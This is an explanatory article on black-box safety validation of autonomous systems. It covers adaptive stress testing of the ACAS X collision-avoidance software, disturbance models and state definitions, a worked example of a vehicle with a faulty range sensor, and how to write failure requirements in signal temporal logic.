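# Safety validation of black-box autonomous systems as a contest between a system under test and an adversary

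## What safety validation asks, and the three parties in it

Safety validation means checking whether an autonomous system, such as a driving policy or an aircraft collision-avoidance system, operates safely in the conditions it will meet in use. Much of the work happens in simulation because testing an unfinished car or aircraft in the real world can be dangerous. Testers often set this up as a contest in which an algorithm acts as the adversary and chooses disturbances (a gust of wind, a wrong sensor reading, another driver braking hard) to make the system fail. The tester then studies any failures that result.

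### Looking for a rare failure on purpose

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is software that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the older system on large transport aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. It rarely fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tested one version in about six million simulated encounters. The rate of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, was about 1.7 per 10,000 encounters, a fifth lower than with TCAS. On a second set of 75 million encounters, the rate was about 3.6 per 10,000, again lower than with TCAS.

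Simulating random encounters until enough of them go wrong is a slow way to find out what the remaining failures look like. A failure usually requires a particular second-by-second sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. Mykel Kochenderfer, whose early work led to ACAS X, complained in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) that validation still relies on brute force, often requiring an enormous number of runs to find even one failure.

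Lee and colleagues went after the failures directly. They took an earlier prototype of ACAS X, drew 100 starting configurations for a pair of aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic, and handed the pilots' own manoeuvres to a search algorithm. For each starting configuration the algorithm ran 2,000 simulated encounters of up to 50 seconds. It scored a run higher the closer the two aircraft came, and once it had a near-collision it preferred versions of it with more ordinary flying. Later runs then concentrated on the openings that had scored well. Eighteen of the 100 searches ended with a near mid-air collision. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, the search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while plain random simulation found none. (The Lincoln Laboratory rates belong to a later version and to other studies, so they are no base rate for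 this search.)

In one of the eighteen, ACAS X advises the first aircraft to climb. The simulated pilot takes five seconds to respond, during which the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the first aircraft starts its climb from below the second. ACAS X then reverses its advice, but the pilot again needs time to respond, and the near-collision comes 36 seconds into the encounter. The timing alone would probably not have caused it. The two aircraft were also turning towards each other, and the first had made two vertical manoeuvres before the advice came. A tester writing scenarios by hand could easily have missed that combination.

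### Who acts on whom, and who observes what

Such a test has three parties, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) shows in a single diagram. ("Cyber-physical" means that software and physical machinery interact over time, as in a car or a planetary rover.) The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose safety is in question, and its decision rule stays fixed throughout. The *environment* is everything in the simulation that the system acts on and observes, including other agents. The *adversary* is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances.

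Suppose a vehicle is driving towards an obstacle, and its controller decides when to brake based on the distance that a faulty range sensor reports. The controller is the system under test. The environment contains the obstacle, the vehicle's motion and the sensor. At each time step, the adversary chooses the sensor's error. The environment combines this error with the true distance to produce a reading, which the controller uses to decide whether to brake. The vehicle then moves to its next position, and the cycle repeats.

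The adversary therefore reaches the system only through the environment. It cannot alter the controller's code or overrule a decision to brake. It can only arrange circumstances in which the controller's own rule leads to a crash. "Adversary" is also a term of art here and implies no malice. The pilots in the ACAS X search were not trying to collide, and much of what an adversary controls in other tests, such as weather or sensor noise, has no intentions at all. (Only one side of the contest adapts, which is a reason to hesitate before calling it a game.)

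What each party observes is separate from what it can affect. The controller receives the reported distance and never the true one. The adversary may observe far more, such as the position and velocity of every vehicle and pedestrian in a driving simulation. It may also observe much less. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X to Lee and colleagues as a compiled program that did not expose its memory, so their search had no access to the full state of the simulation. The search chose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generators, and after each step it received only the step's probability, whether a near-collision had occurred, and the distance between the aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a more practical reason for using seeds in this problem: the simulator combines models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and controlling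 every part of it explicitly would be a lot of work. An adversary can work with even less information, using only the outcomes of finished runs.

### Validation, verification and the kind of claim a run can refute

Engineers use *verification* to mean proving that a system meets its requirements, and *validation* to mean ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose where it will operate. A system can meet its requirements and still fail its purpose. For example, the vehicle's controller may be required to brake fully whenever the reported distance drops below some value. The controller can do so in every run, and the vehicle can still hit the obstacle because the sensor reported too large a distance. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that many of the algorithms they survey serve both purposes, but they prefer the word validation because the tests they consider put a full-scale prototype into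 a simulated operating environment.

Safety in this sense is therefore a property of the system and its surroundings together. The requirement "The vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians" concerns both the vehicle and pedestrians, so nobody can check it by examining the vehicle's software alone.

The same sentence illustrates a second distinction, for which Corso and colleagues cite Alpern and Schneider (1987). A *safety property* is a statement that a specified bad event never happens, while a *liveness property* is a statement that a specified good event eventually happens. One finite run can refute a safety property. If the vehicle touches the obstacle at the ninth second, the property is false whatever happens afterwards. A liveness property can't be refuted this way, because a vehicle that has not reached its destination when the simulation stops might have got there a minute later.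 Showing that it never would takes a formal argument about all the ways the run could continue. Since the adversary produces only finite runs, this style of testing suits safety properties.

The restriction to safety properties is less limiting than it may seem, because adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The vehicle eventually comes within ten feet of its goal" is a liveness property. If the requirement adds "within 100 seconds", a single 100-second run can refute it. Corso and colleagues use a requirement of this form as an example of a safety property.

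### Black, gray and white boxes

Testing methods also differ in how much they use the system's internals. A *white-box* system is one that the tester can describe analytically or in a formal modelling language. A *black-box* system is one that the tester can run but whose internals are unknown or too complex to reason about. *Gray-box* systems lie in between. ACAS X was a black box to Lee and colleagues because they had only the compiled program. A large neural network is usually a black box because it is too complex to reason about, even for an owner who can inspect every weight.

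Formal verification, a white-box method, builds a mathematical model of the system and then proves or exhaustively checks that the safety property holds. If it succeeds, it rules out every violation in the model, which no amount of simulation can do. Writing in 2020, Corso and colleagues cited 2017 work in which Katz and others verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but judged that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for such techniques. That size limit will probably change. Lee and colleagues note that even for conventional systems, people who apply formal methods often simplify the model or check only part of the system, and then the proof covers only the simplified version.

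Black-box testing avoids this because it only requires that the system can run, so outsiders can use it too. In a plain-language companion to the survey, the Stanford AI Lab mentions third-party organisations that assess systems for regulators, and companies that would rather not reveal how their product works.

In exchange, the tester gives up proof, because a search that finds no failures does not show that none exist. For example, 82 of the ACAS X searches ended without a near-collision, and for each of them Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no near-collision was reachable from that starting configuration or the algorithm had missed one. More sampling without finding a failure should raise confidence, but it is hard to say by how much, and Stanford AI Lab lists this question among the field's open problems.

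Black-box search also has a smaller drawback. Corso (2021) observes in *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* that it produces individual failing runs but no general description of what they have in common. Lee and colleagues, for example, grouped the ACAS X near-collisions by hand. A test built from named scenarios, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", starts with that description but may miss failures that nobody thought to name.

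### Where the formulation came from

Researchers working on control systems developed methods for finding failures with an optimiser around 2010. They called this *falsification*, which means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. An optimiser needs a quantity to minimise, and Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010) defined one called *robustness*, which decreases as a run gets closer to violating a formally written requirement. In 2011, Annapureddy and others published S-TaLiRo, a tool that minimises robustness with general-purpose optimisation methods.

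Lee, Kochenderfer and others introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 on the ACAS X problem. It searches for the most likely failure, whereas falsification tools had looked for the most severe one. Lee and colleagues justify this change with the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver, human or automatic, could avoid that crash, and in many domains a determined adversary can almost always produce something like it, so testers learn little from the mere existence of a failure. Adaptive stress testing also treats the disturbances as a sequence of decisions and applies reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and reward. Earlier optimisers had not used the order of events. By 2018 Koren and others had applied the method to autonomous cars.

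By then people were attacking much the same problem with optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling (a statistical way to estimate the chance of rare events). The survey by Corso and colleagues described all four using one notation and one set of goals. The journal version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2021. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* now teaches the formulation, starting with how to set up a validation problem before covering falsification, failure probabilities and formal methods. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), follows the same order. A preprint was out by May 2025, and booksellers list the MIT Press edition for 10 November 2026.

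### The choices a tester makes

The survey describes the process as four steps: state the safety property, choose a cost function to guide the search, choose an algorithm, and run it until it finds a failure or has covered enough of the possibilities. These steps require an existing simulator, so a tester starting from nothing has a few more decisions to make, roughly in this order.

1. Where to draw the boundary between system and environment. In the ACAS X search the pilots were on the environment's side, so their five-second delay was a condition the software had to cope with. Put the pilot inside the system and the same delay becomes a defect of the thing being tested.
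2. Which disturbances the adversary may choose, and how likely each one is in real operation. Lee and colleagues let the search control how pilots flew on their own initiative. They kept the sensors free of noise and had every pilot obey every advisory after a fixed delay. Their search therefore could not have found a failure that depends on a bad sensor reading, however long it ran.
3. What counts as failure. For aircraft there was a ready-made definition in feet. For the vehicle and its obstacle the tester has to decide whether only contact counts or whether stopping a hand's breadth away is already too close.
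4. What the adversary is after: any failure at all, the most probable one, or an estimate of how often failures happen.
5. What information the adversary gets, and when. The options run from the full state at every time step down to a single verdict after the run is over.
6. How to search. This comes late because the earlier answers narrow it down. An algorithm that plans its next disturbance from the current state, for example, is no use if the simulator does not expose the state.
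7. How to interpret what comes back. Some of the near-collisions in the ACAS X search came from a pilot who was flying level and then suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other aircraft just before the two passed. In reality ACAS X would already have warned the pilot about nearby traffic, which makes such blunders rarer, and the simulator did not model the effect of that warning. Lee and colleagues concluded that these failures are even less likely than their model implied. They also noted that the designers could tune ACAS X to intervene earlier in such cases, but only at the price of more alerts in ordinary flight.

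## Writing the test as a loop of states, observations, actions and disturbances

To run the test in a simulator, a tester must express the boundary between the system and its environment as functions that specify each part's inputs and outputs at every time step. Lee and colleagues defined these functions for adaptive stress testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) adopts them almost unchanged to test collision-avoidance software for ships.

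### One time step

Call the system under test $\mathcal{M}$ and the environment $\mathcal{E}$. The system carries some memory from step to step, and $\mu_t$ stands for its contents at time $t$. The environment has a state $z_t$, which holds positions, speeds, weather and whatever else the simulation keeps track of. At time $t$ the system receives an observation $o_t$ and responds with an action $a_t$, while the adversary supplies a disturbance $x_t$. In the most general form,

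$$\mu_{t+1},\; a_t = \mathcal{M}(o_{1:t})$$

$$z_{t+1},\; o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(a_{1:t},\; x_{1:t})$$

where $o_{1:t}$ means all the observations from the first to the $t$-th. In the first line, the system's action can depend on everything it has observed so far and on nothing else. The true state $z_t$ does not appear there. The disturbance appears only in the second line, which is the rule that the adversary reaches the system only through the environment, written as an equation.

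Carrying whole histories along is clumsy. Suppose $\mu_t$ already contains everything from past observations that still matters to the system, and $z_t$ everything from past actions and disturbances that still matters to the environment. Then the histories can go:

$$\mu_{t+1},\; a_t = \mathcal{M}(\mu_t,\; o_t)$$

$$z_{t+1},\; o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(z_t,\; a_t,\; x_t)$$

Lee and colleagues use this shorter form when the simulator exposes its full state. They stack the two parts into a single simulator state, $s_t = [\mu_t, z_t]$. A state is complete if, given that state and the next disturbance, knowing the simulation's earlier history wouldn't improve your prediction of what comes next. This is called the *Markov property*. A tester can save a complete state to disk, reload it later and continue the run as if it had never been interrupted.

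Definitions of the state differ in what they include. Corso and colleagues define $s_t$ as the state of the environment. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) includes the position and orientation of every road user and the internal state of the driving policy. This wider definition is safer, because the Markov property fails if the system has any memory that the state leaves out.

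In the equations above, the environment produces the next observation along with its next state, so a disturbance that corrupts a sensor at time $t$ affects what the system reads at time $t+1$. Between the two steps, the corrupted reading is in neither the system's memory nor the true positions, but the next action depends on it. The stacked state $z_t$ is therefore complete only if it also includes the reading the system has not yet used. Alternatively, the sensor can take its reading at the start of each step, so that $x_t$ affects $o_t$ immediately.

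### The vehicle and the obstacle in full

The vehicle with the faulty range sensor works the second way, and it is small enough to check by hand.

- The road is a row of cells. The vehicle starts 3 cells from the obstacle, and a run lasts 3 steps.
- At each step the sensor reports the gap plus an error $x$. The error is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, whatever the gap is and whatever the earlier errors were.
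- If the reading is at least 3, the vehicle advances one cell. Otherwise it parks, and it stays parked for the rest of the run.
- A gap of 0 is a collision.

The errors only make the gap look longer than it is. The example leaves out errors that make the gap look shorter, because they could make the vehicle park too early but could never cause a collision.

In the loop's notation, $z_t$ is the gap, and $\mu_t$ is a single bit for whether the vehicle is driving or parked. The observation is $o_t = z_t + x_t$. The action is either to advance, which reduces the gap to $z_t - 1$, or to stay, which leaves it at $z_t$. A full state is a pair such as (3, driving).

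At the first step the gap is 3, so the reading is at least 3 and the vehicle advances whatever the error. At the second step the gap is 2, and the vehicle advances only if the error is 1 or 2. If it advances, the gap at the third step is 1, and the reading reaches 3 only if the error is 2. With three possible errors at each of three steps, there are 27 disturbance trajectories, which fall into three groups.

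| Errors | Readings | Gap over the run | Disturbance trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 0$ | 3 to 5, then 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2 (parked) | 9 |
| $x_2 \geq 1$ and $x_3 \leq 1$ | 3 to 5, then 3 or 4, then 1 or 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1 (parked) | 12 |
| $x_2 \geq 1$ and $x_3 = 2$ | 3 to 5, then 3 or 4, then 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 (collision) | 6 |

The six failing trajectories are (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 2), (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). With an accurate sensor, the vehicle parks two cells short of the obstacle. The controller's rule is sensible and leaves some margin, and only two wrong readings in a row, the second of them large, use it up.

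### From a loop to a single function

Substituting the system's equation into the environment's removes the action and the observation, and one step of the whole simulation becomes

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t).$$

Now start from a fixed initial state $s_1$ and apply this repeatedly. The second state is $f(s_1, x_1)$, the third is $f(f(s_1, x_1), x_2)$, and so on. Every state in the run depends on the disturbances alone, because everything else is fixed. Corso and colleagues write the result as

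$$\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole disturbance trajectory and $\mathbf{s}$ the whole state trajectory. (They use the letter $f$ for both the single step and the complete run.) In the example, $f$ takes (0, 1, 2) and returns the states (3, driving), (2, driving), (1, driving), (0, driving).

The system still reacts during the run, even though the adversary can supply the complete list of disturbances beforehand. The controller takes a reading and makes a decision at every step, but both now happen inside $f$.

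The compact form also shows that many disturbance trajectories can produce the same state trajectory. The example has 27 disturbance trajectories but only three state trajectories. The six disturbance trajectories that end in failure all produce the same collision, with the same gaps at the same times, so a tester who counted them as six separate faults would be overcounting. On a real system the overlap is harder to spot because the states are continuous and no two runs coincide exactly.

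To use $f(\mathbf{x})$, a tester only needs to start a run of the simulator, supply a list of numbers and look at the result. Using $f(s_t, x_t)$ also requires putting the simulator into a chosen state and advancing it by one step, which a compiled program may not allow.

Fixing the initial state restricts the search for failures. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) object in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* that existing methods search from only a small range of initial conditions. In the vehicle example, a starting gap of 4 makes all 27 disturbance trajectories safe, because the vehicle cannot reach the obstacle within three steps. From a gap of 2, six trajectories again end in a collision, but they are a different six. The first error must now be at least 1 and the second must be 2, while the third no longer matters. A tester who wants to cover several starting points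 can repeat the search for each one, as Lee and colleagues did with their 100 aircraft encounters, or let the adversary choose the starting point as another disturbance, $x_0$, with its own probability.

### Changing the world, or only the report of it

In the vehicle example, the adversary changes only the reported gap and does not move anything. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk that demonstrates methods from the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, applies the same idea to aircraft. Two aircraft are on a collision course, and a series of observation errors misleads the controller that is supposed to keep them apart. The failures in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a study of three driving policies in situations such as highway merges and blind left turns, also come from errors in the models of sensors such as GPS and radar.

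A disturbance can also change the world itself while the sensors measure it accurately. In the ACAS X search, for example, the sensors had no noise and the disturbances were unexpected manoeuvres by the pilots.

The textbook separates these cases by dividing the simulation into an agent, an environment and a sensor. The agent is what the safety-validation papers call the system under test. One step then looks like this:

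$$o_t = \text{sensor}(s_t,\; x_t^{\text{sensor}})$$

$$a_t = \text{agent}(o_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = \text{environment}(s_t,\; a_t,\; x_t^{\text{env}})$$

If the agent has memory, that memory is part of $s_t$, and the agent reads it along with the observation. Separating out the sensor doesn't change the mathematics, because Lee and colleagues' environment function already contains it, but it does make the tester specify where each disturbance enters.

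Another disturbance can enter between the second line and the third, since the action that a system chooses may differ from the action that its machinery carries out. Robust Gymnasium, a software package for training and testing reinforcement-learning agents under disturbances, can perturb both observations and actions. Its *Observation Disruptor* takes the true state $s_t$ and gives the agent a perturbed one, $D_s(s_t)$, which the agent uses to choose its action. Its *Action Disruptor* takes the chosen action $a_t$ and passes $D_a(a_t)$ to the environment, to represent inaccurate or malfunctioning machinery. The package can also perturb the agent's reward. That affects an agent that is still learning, but safety validation tests a fixed decision rule, so a false reward would have no effect on it.

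The three entry points call for different repairs. Suppose the vehicle's sensor is perfect but the obstacle can roll one cell towards it at any step. The vehicle advances from 3 to 2, the obstacle rolls and makes the gap 1, the vehicle reads 1 and parks, and the obstacle rolls again and hits it. Once the gap is 1, no change to the braking rule can prevent contact, because the vehicle cannot reverse. Now suppose the sensor is perfect and the obstacle stays put, but the brakes sometimes fail to hold and the vehicle slides forward a cell. Better brakes or a larger margin would help in that case. If only the sensor is faulty, a second sensor would help, but it would not fix faulty brakes.

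Some disturbances don't fit neatly under one of the three headings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gives the example of a cart that balances a pole. A neural network chooses the horizontal force $F$ on the cart, and the adversary adds a disturbance force $\delta F$ at each step, so the cart responds to $F + \delta F$. The cart moves the same way whether $\delta F$ represents a push from outside or a badly calibrated motor, but the source affects how large $\delta F$ can reasonably be and how often it can be that large.

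Corso and Kochenderfer studied a trickier case, a simulated autonomous car trying to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. Their method looks for short descriptions of disturbances that reliably lead to a collision. For one starting position, it found that the cars collide when the oncoming driver switches on the turn signal and then drives straight on. The autonomous car predicts that the other vehicle will turn, so it starts its own turn. The signal really is on, so the observation is accurate, and the signal exerts no physical force. It causes a collision only because the car uses it to predict what the other driver will do. Checking the sensors would not have revealed this weakness, and neither would a simulation in which other drivers have positions and speeds but no turn signals.

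### How likely each disturbance is

The adversary may choose any disturbance trajectory. The *disturbance model* gives how probable that trajectory would be in real operation. Corso and colleagues allow the model to be a probability for a single disturbance, $p(x)$, a probability that depends on the state, $p(x \mid s)$, or a probability for the whole trajectory, $p(\mathbf{x})$. For continuous quantities such as acceleration, these are probability densities.

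Letting a disturbance's probability depend on the state is useful when the same disturbance is likely in one situation and unlikely in another. A range sensor may be more error-prone at long distances, and a pedestrian is more likely to stop at the kerb than in the middle of the road. The vehicle's sensor is simpler, with the same three probabilities in every state.

Both Lee and colleagues and Corso and colleagues name expert knowledge and data as the sources of such a model. The left-turn experiment seems to rely on expert knowledge, since its probabilities are round numbers. At each step of 0.18 seconds, the oncoming driver has a probability of 0.01 each for a medium speed-up and a medium slow-down, and 0.001 each for a major speed-up, a major slow-down, a switch of the turn signal and a change of mind about turning. The remaining 0.976 goes to no disturbance. One way to check these numbers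 is to convert them into waiting times. A probability of 0.001 every 0.18 seconds comes to about once in three minutes, so this driver switches the turn signal for no reason about 20 times an hour, which is a lot. The numbers also only suit this step length, because halving the step without changing them would make the disturbances twice as frequent.

The choice of disturbance model can determine which kind of failure a search reports. In a second experiment, Corso and Kochenderfer had a car approach a crosswalk from 35 metres away while a pedestrian tried to cross. The disturbance at each step consists of six numbers, two each for the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the pedestrian's measured position and the error in the measured velocity. They ran the search under two disturbance models, keeping the car, the street and the starting positions the same. In the first model, position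 errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and velocity errors 0.5 metres per second. In the second, the standard deviations were 1 metre and 1 metre per second.

Under the first model, the description involved only the pedestrian's movement. The pedestrian walks at an almost constant speed and meets the car just as it passes the crosswalk. Under the second, the description also included a velocity error that makes the car misjudge where the pedestrian is. Each description led to a collision in every trial. Read alone, the first might lead someone to work on how the car plans around pedestrians, and the second might lead them to buy better sensors. The paper gives one description per model, from a search that starts at random, so some of the difference may be luck. But a difference in this direction is expected, because a search that favors likely failures will use whichever errors the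 model makes likely.

#### Independence over time

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, given the state. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product of single-step terms:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

The assumption of independence given the state still allows earlier disturbances to affect later ones, but only by changing the state. In the vehicle example, the probabilities are the same in every state, so the errors are independent even without conditioning on the state.

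Sensor errors often wouldn't be independent from one step to the next. A sensor with mud on it, for example, gives one wrong reading after another. Under the example's model, two errors of 2 in a row have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If half of all errors of 2 are followed by another one, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. Nothing in the simulated motion would reveal the mistake. The tester would find the same six failing trajectories but badly misjudge how often to expect them.

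The usual fix is to enlarge the state. If the state includes the last error, then $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ can assign a higher probability to a repeat, and the product formula is correct again. This works well when the next disturbance depends on the last one or the last few.

Sometimes the dependence reaches further back. In the crosswalk experiment, Corso and Kochenderfer treat the sensor errors as independent but not the pedestrian's acceleration, because people do not change their acceleration from full forward to full backward in a fifth of a second. They model the acceleration over the whole run as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over entire curves. The correlation between the accelerations at two times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

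$$\exp\left(-\frac{(t_1 - t_2)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

with a characteristic length $\ell$ of 0.4 seconds. For consecutive steps, which are 0.2 seconds apart, this gives about 0.88. After 0.4 seconds it is 0.61, and after a full second only 0.04. With this kind of curve, remembering the last value is not quite enough, and it is simpler to give one joint probability for the whole trajectory, as they do.

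The ship tests led to a third approach. Sitorus and colleagues describe earlier work in which the adversary steered another ship directly, by choosing new forward, sideways and rotational accelerations at fixed, frequent intervals. This found collisions, but the paths could be jerky in a way that no real crew would steer, with the other ship sometimes turning continually towards the one under test. In their own method, the adversary chooses waypoints for the other ship. It can choose a new waypoint only when that ship is close enough to the current one, and each new waypoint must take the ship closer to its destination. The path is smooth because the simulated ship has to sail from one point to the next, so the tester does not need to write smoothness into the probabilities. However, the adversary can no longer produce a sudden swerve, even a realistic one.

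#### Bounds in place of probabilities

A tester who has no trustworthy probabilities can set a hard limit on disturbances and allow every disturbance within it. For example, the sensor maker may guarantee an error of at most one cell without saying how often errors occur. The vehicle is safe with errors of 0 or 1, but not with errors of up to 2. Under the one-cell limit, it reads at most 2 at a gap of 1, so it parks, and none of the eight remaining disturbance trajectories ends in a collision. Such limits suit methods that compute the *reachable set*, meaning all the states the simulation could get into. The JuliaCon talk includes this calculation for bounded noise.

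The drawback is that the results depend heavily on the limit. A tight limit can leave out real dangers, while a loose one admits failures like the oncoming car that swerves at the last moment, and the model doesn't mark them as far-fetched. Limits can also encode rules of conduct. Corso and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Qin and others that penalises disturbances outside a set of constraints so that the other cars in a driving test obey traffic laws, although real drivers sometimes break them.

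The two approaches combine easily. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) assumes that disturbances stay within a bounded set and are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution, from which the tester has only samples. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.) These assumptions reasonably describe the situation of a tester with sensor logs, although logs from one afternoon with a muddy sensor would violate the independence assumption.

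*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists as one of the method's weaknesses that it needs accurate models of every actor in the scenario. These models become harder to build as the number of actors grows, because a model of one pedestrian's acceleration doesn't describe how two pedestrians react to each other.

### Mistakes in the model and how to notice them

Writing the loop as $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$ assumes that the disturbances account for everything that can vary between runs. Suppose the vehicle's wheels slip on one in ten commands to advance, leaving it where it is, and the simulator decides this with its own random draw. Then the disturbance trajectory (0, 1, 2) leads to a collision only if all three advances succeed, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of runs. The other runs with the same input end safely. Because $\mathbf{x}$ no longer determines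 $\mathbf{s}$, there is no such function $f$, and an engineer who tries to reproduce a reported failure may well not succeed.

The symptom is easy to check for, because running the same input twice should give identical runs. If it doesn't, the tester can make the slip a disturbance of its own with probability 0.1, or fix the random draws by setting the simulator's seed. Lee and colleagues assume that all the randomness in their simulator comes from a generator whose seed the search can set. The tester may also leave the slip random, but then each disturbance trajectory has a probability of failing instead of a definite outcome, and one run is not enough to estimate that probability.

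#### Memory missing from the state

A different mistake is to leave some of the system's memory out of the state. Suppose a tester records only the vehicle's gap. In one run, the gap is 2 and the error is 1 at the second step, so the vehicle reads 3 and advances to a gap of 1. In another run, the vehicle parks at the second step. At the third step the gap is 2 and the error is 1, so the vehicle again reads 3, but it stays where it is because it has already parked. The recorded state and the disturbance are the same in both cases but the results differ, so the simulation appears to violate the Markov property. Adding a bit to the state for whether the vehicle is driving or parked fixes this.

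In larger simulations, the missing memory is seldom so obvious. The simulated pilots in the ACAS X search wait five seconds before they follow an advisory. Two encounters can have the same positions, speeds and headings, but in only one of them did the system tell a pilot to climb four seconds ago. A second later, that pilot's aircraft starts to climb, while the same aircraft in the other encounter does not. The countdown in the pilot's model is therefore part of the state, even though no instrument on either aircraft would show it.

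Missing memory and stray randomness both make the same situation lead to different results. The tester can tell them apart by repeating the run from the beginning with the same disturbances. If the cause is missing memory, the result is the same every time, and the discrepancy appears only when the tester restores a saved state halfway through and continues from there. If the cause is randomness, repeated full runs also give different results.

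Sometimes the system has memory that the tester cannot read. Sitorus and colleagues build their simulated ship by *co-simulation*, which connects separate programs for parts such as the engine, steering and navigation. Different companies may supply these programs in compiled form to protect their designs, and the programs exchange only agreed inputs and outputs at set moments. Several hidden states can then produce the same outputs, so an adversary that picks its next disturbance from the current outputs alone may treat different situations as the same. Sitorus and colleagues note that the complete history of outputs and disturbances would serve as a state, but it grows longer with every step. An adversary that fixes all its disturbances before the run begins avoids this problem because it doesn't use the state.

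#### Perception on the wrong side of the boundary

Many autonomous systems have software between the sensor and the decision, such as a program that finds pedestrians in a camera image. The tester has to decide whether this software belongs to the system under test. If it does, the simulator must produce the sensor's raw output, such as the pixels of a camera image. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* addresses systems of this kind, whose controllers take in high-dimensional sensor data that the simulation has to generate as it runs. If the perception software is left out, the simulator can give the planner a list of objects with some errors added. This takes much less computation, but the test then relies on the tester's guess about the perception software's mistakes instead of running the software itself.

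A small change to the vehicle can make the results wrong. Suppose the real vehicle has a plausibility check. After advancing one cell, it expects the next reading to be one lower than the last, and it parks if it isn't. The failing trajectory (0, 1, 2) gives readings of 3, 3 and 3. The second reading should have been 2, so the vehicle parks safely, two cells from the obstacle. The check prevents failure in five of the six failing trajectories, all except (2, 2, 2), whose readings of 5, 4 and 3 fall by one each time.

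A tester who left the check out of the simulation, perhaps because it runs on the sensor's own chip, would report five failures that cannot happen in the real vehicle. The sixth failure, three errors of 2 in a row, would look the least interesting because it is the least likely of the six if errors are independent. But a sensor mounted two cells too far back produces a constant error of 2, so the independence assumption probably gives the wrong likelihood for the only one of the six failures that can happen.

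The corresponding advice is to disturb the signal before any software processes it. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a study of small devices that run AI models close to their sensors, introduces faults such as noise, constant bias, saturation, missing samples, dead regions and timing jitter before any preprocessing. It separates these faults from cases in which the sensor works properly but the data no longer resemble the training data. When a camera system fails to recognize a pedestrian correctly, a dirty lens might be an example of the first problem and an unfamiliar costume an example of the second. Adding a random offset to the pedestrian's position doesn't represent either very well, because real recognition errors depend on what is in the picture. For example, the software may lose a pedestrian for two seconds against a dark wall but track her perfectly everywhere else.

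## Defining failure and giving the adversary a goal

Every disturbance trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ produces a state trajectory $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, and the tester must define which state trajectories are failures. Corso and colleagues write the safety property as $\psi$, where $\mathbf{s} \in \psi$ means that a run satisfies the property and $\mathbf{s} \notin \psi$ means that it is a failure.

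### Failure as a set of states

The simplest safety property is a list of states that must never occur. For the vehicle, the list contains every state in which the gap is 0, and a run fails if it reaches one of them. Lee and colleagues define failure the same way, as a region of the simulator's state space.

This works when a single moment is enough to show a failure. To check a deadline, such as whether a robot reached its goal within 100 seconds, the tester has to add a clock to the state. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way for regulators to check robot controllers that they cannot look inside, gives two harder cases. A robot may oscillate, or drift slowly towards a failure, while each of its states looks safe on its own. For requirements like these, it is easier to describe the whole trajectory.

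### Writing the requirement in signal temporal logic

A tester could describe the trajectory in English, but a small word such as "or" can make the description wrong. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) list as a failure any state in which the longitudinal or lateral distance between a car and a pedestrian is less than 0.5 metres. Taken literally, this includes a pedestrian crossing the road 20 metres ahead of the car, because the lateral distance falls to zero as she passes in front of it. They presumably meant that both distances must be small.

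*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, as in $d_v < 100$. The symbols $\neg$ (not), $\land$ (and) and $\lor$ (or) combine them. Two further symbols refer to time: $\Box$ means that a statement always holds, and $\Diamond$ that it holds at some point. A time interval can follow either symbol. (A third, $\mathcal{U}$, means that one statement holds at least until another becomes true.)

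The survey by Corso and colleagues writes the separation rule for two aircraft as

$$\psi:\quad \Box_{[0,\infty]}\, \neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\land\, d_v < 100)$$

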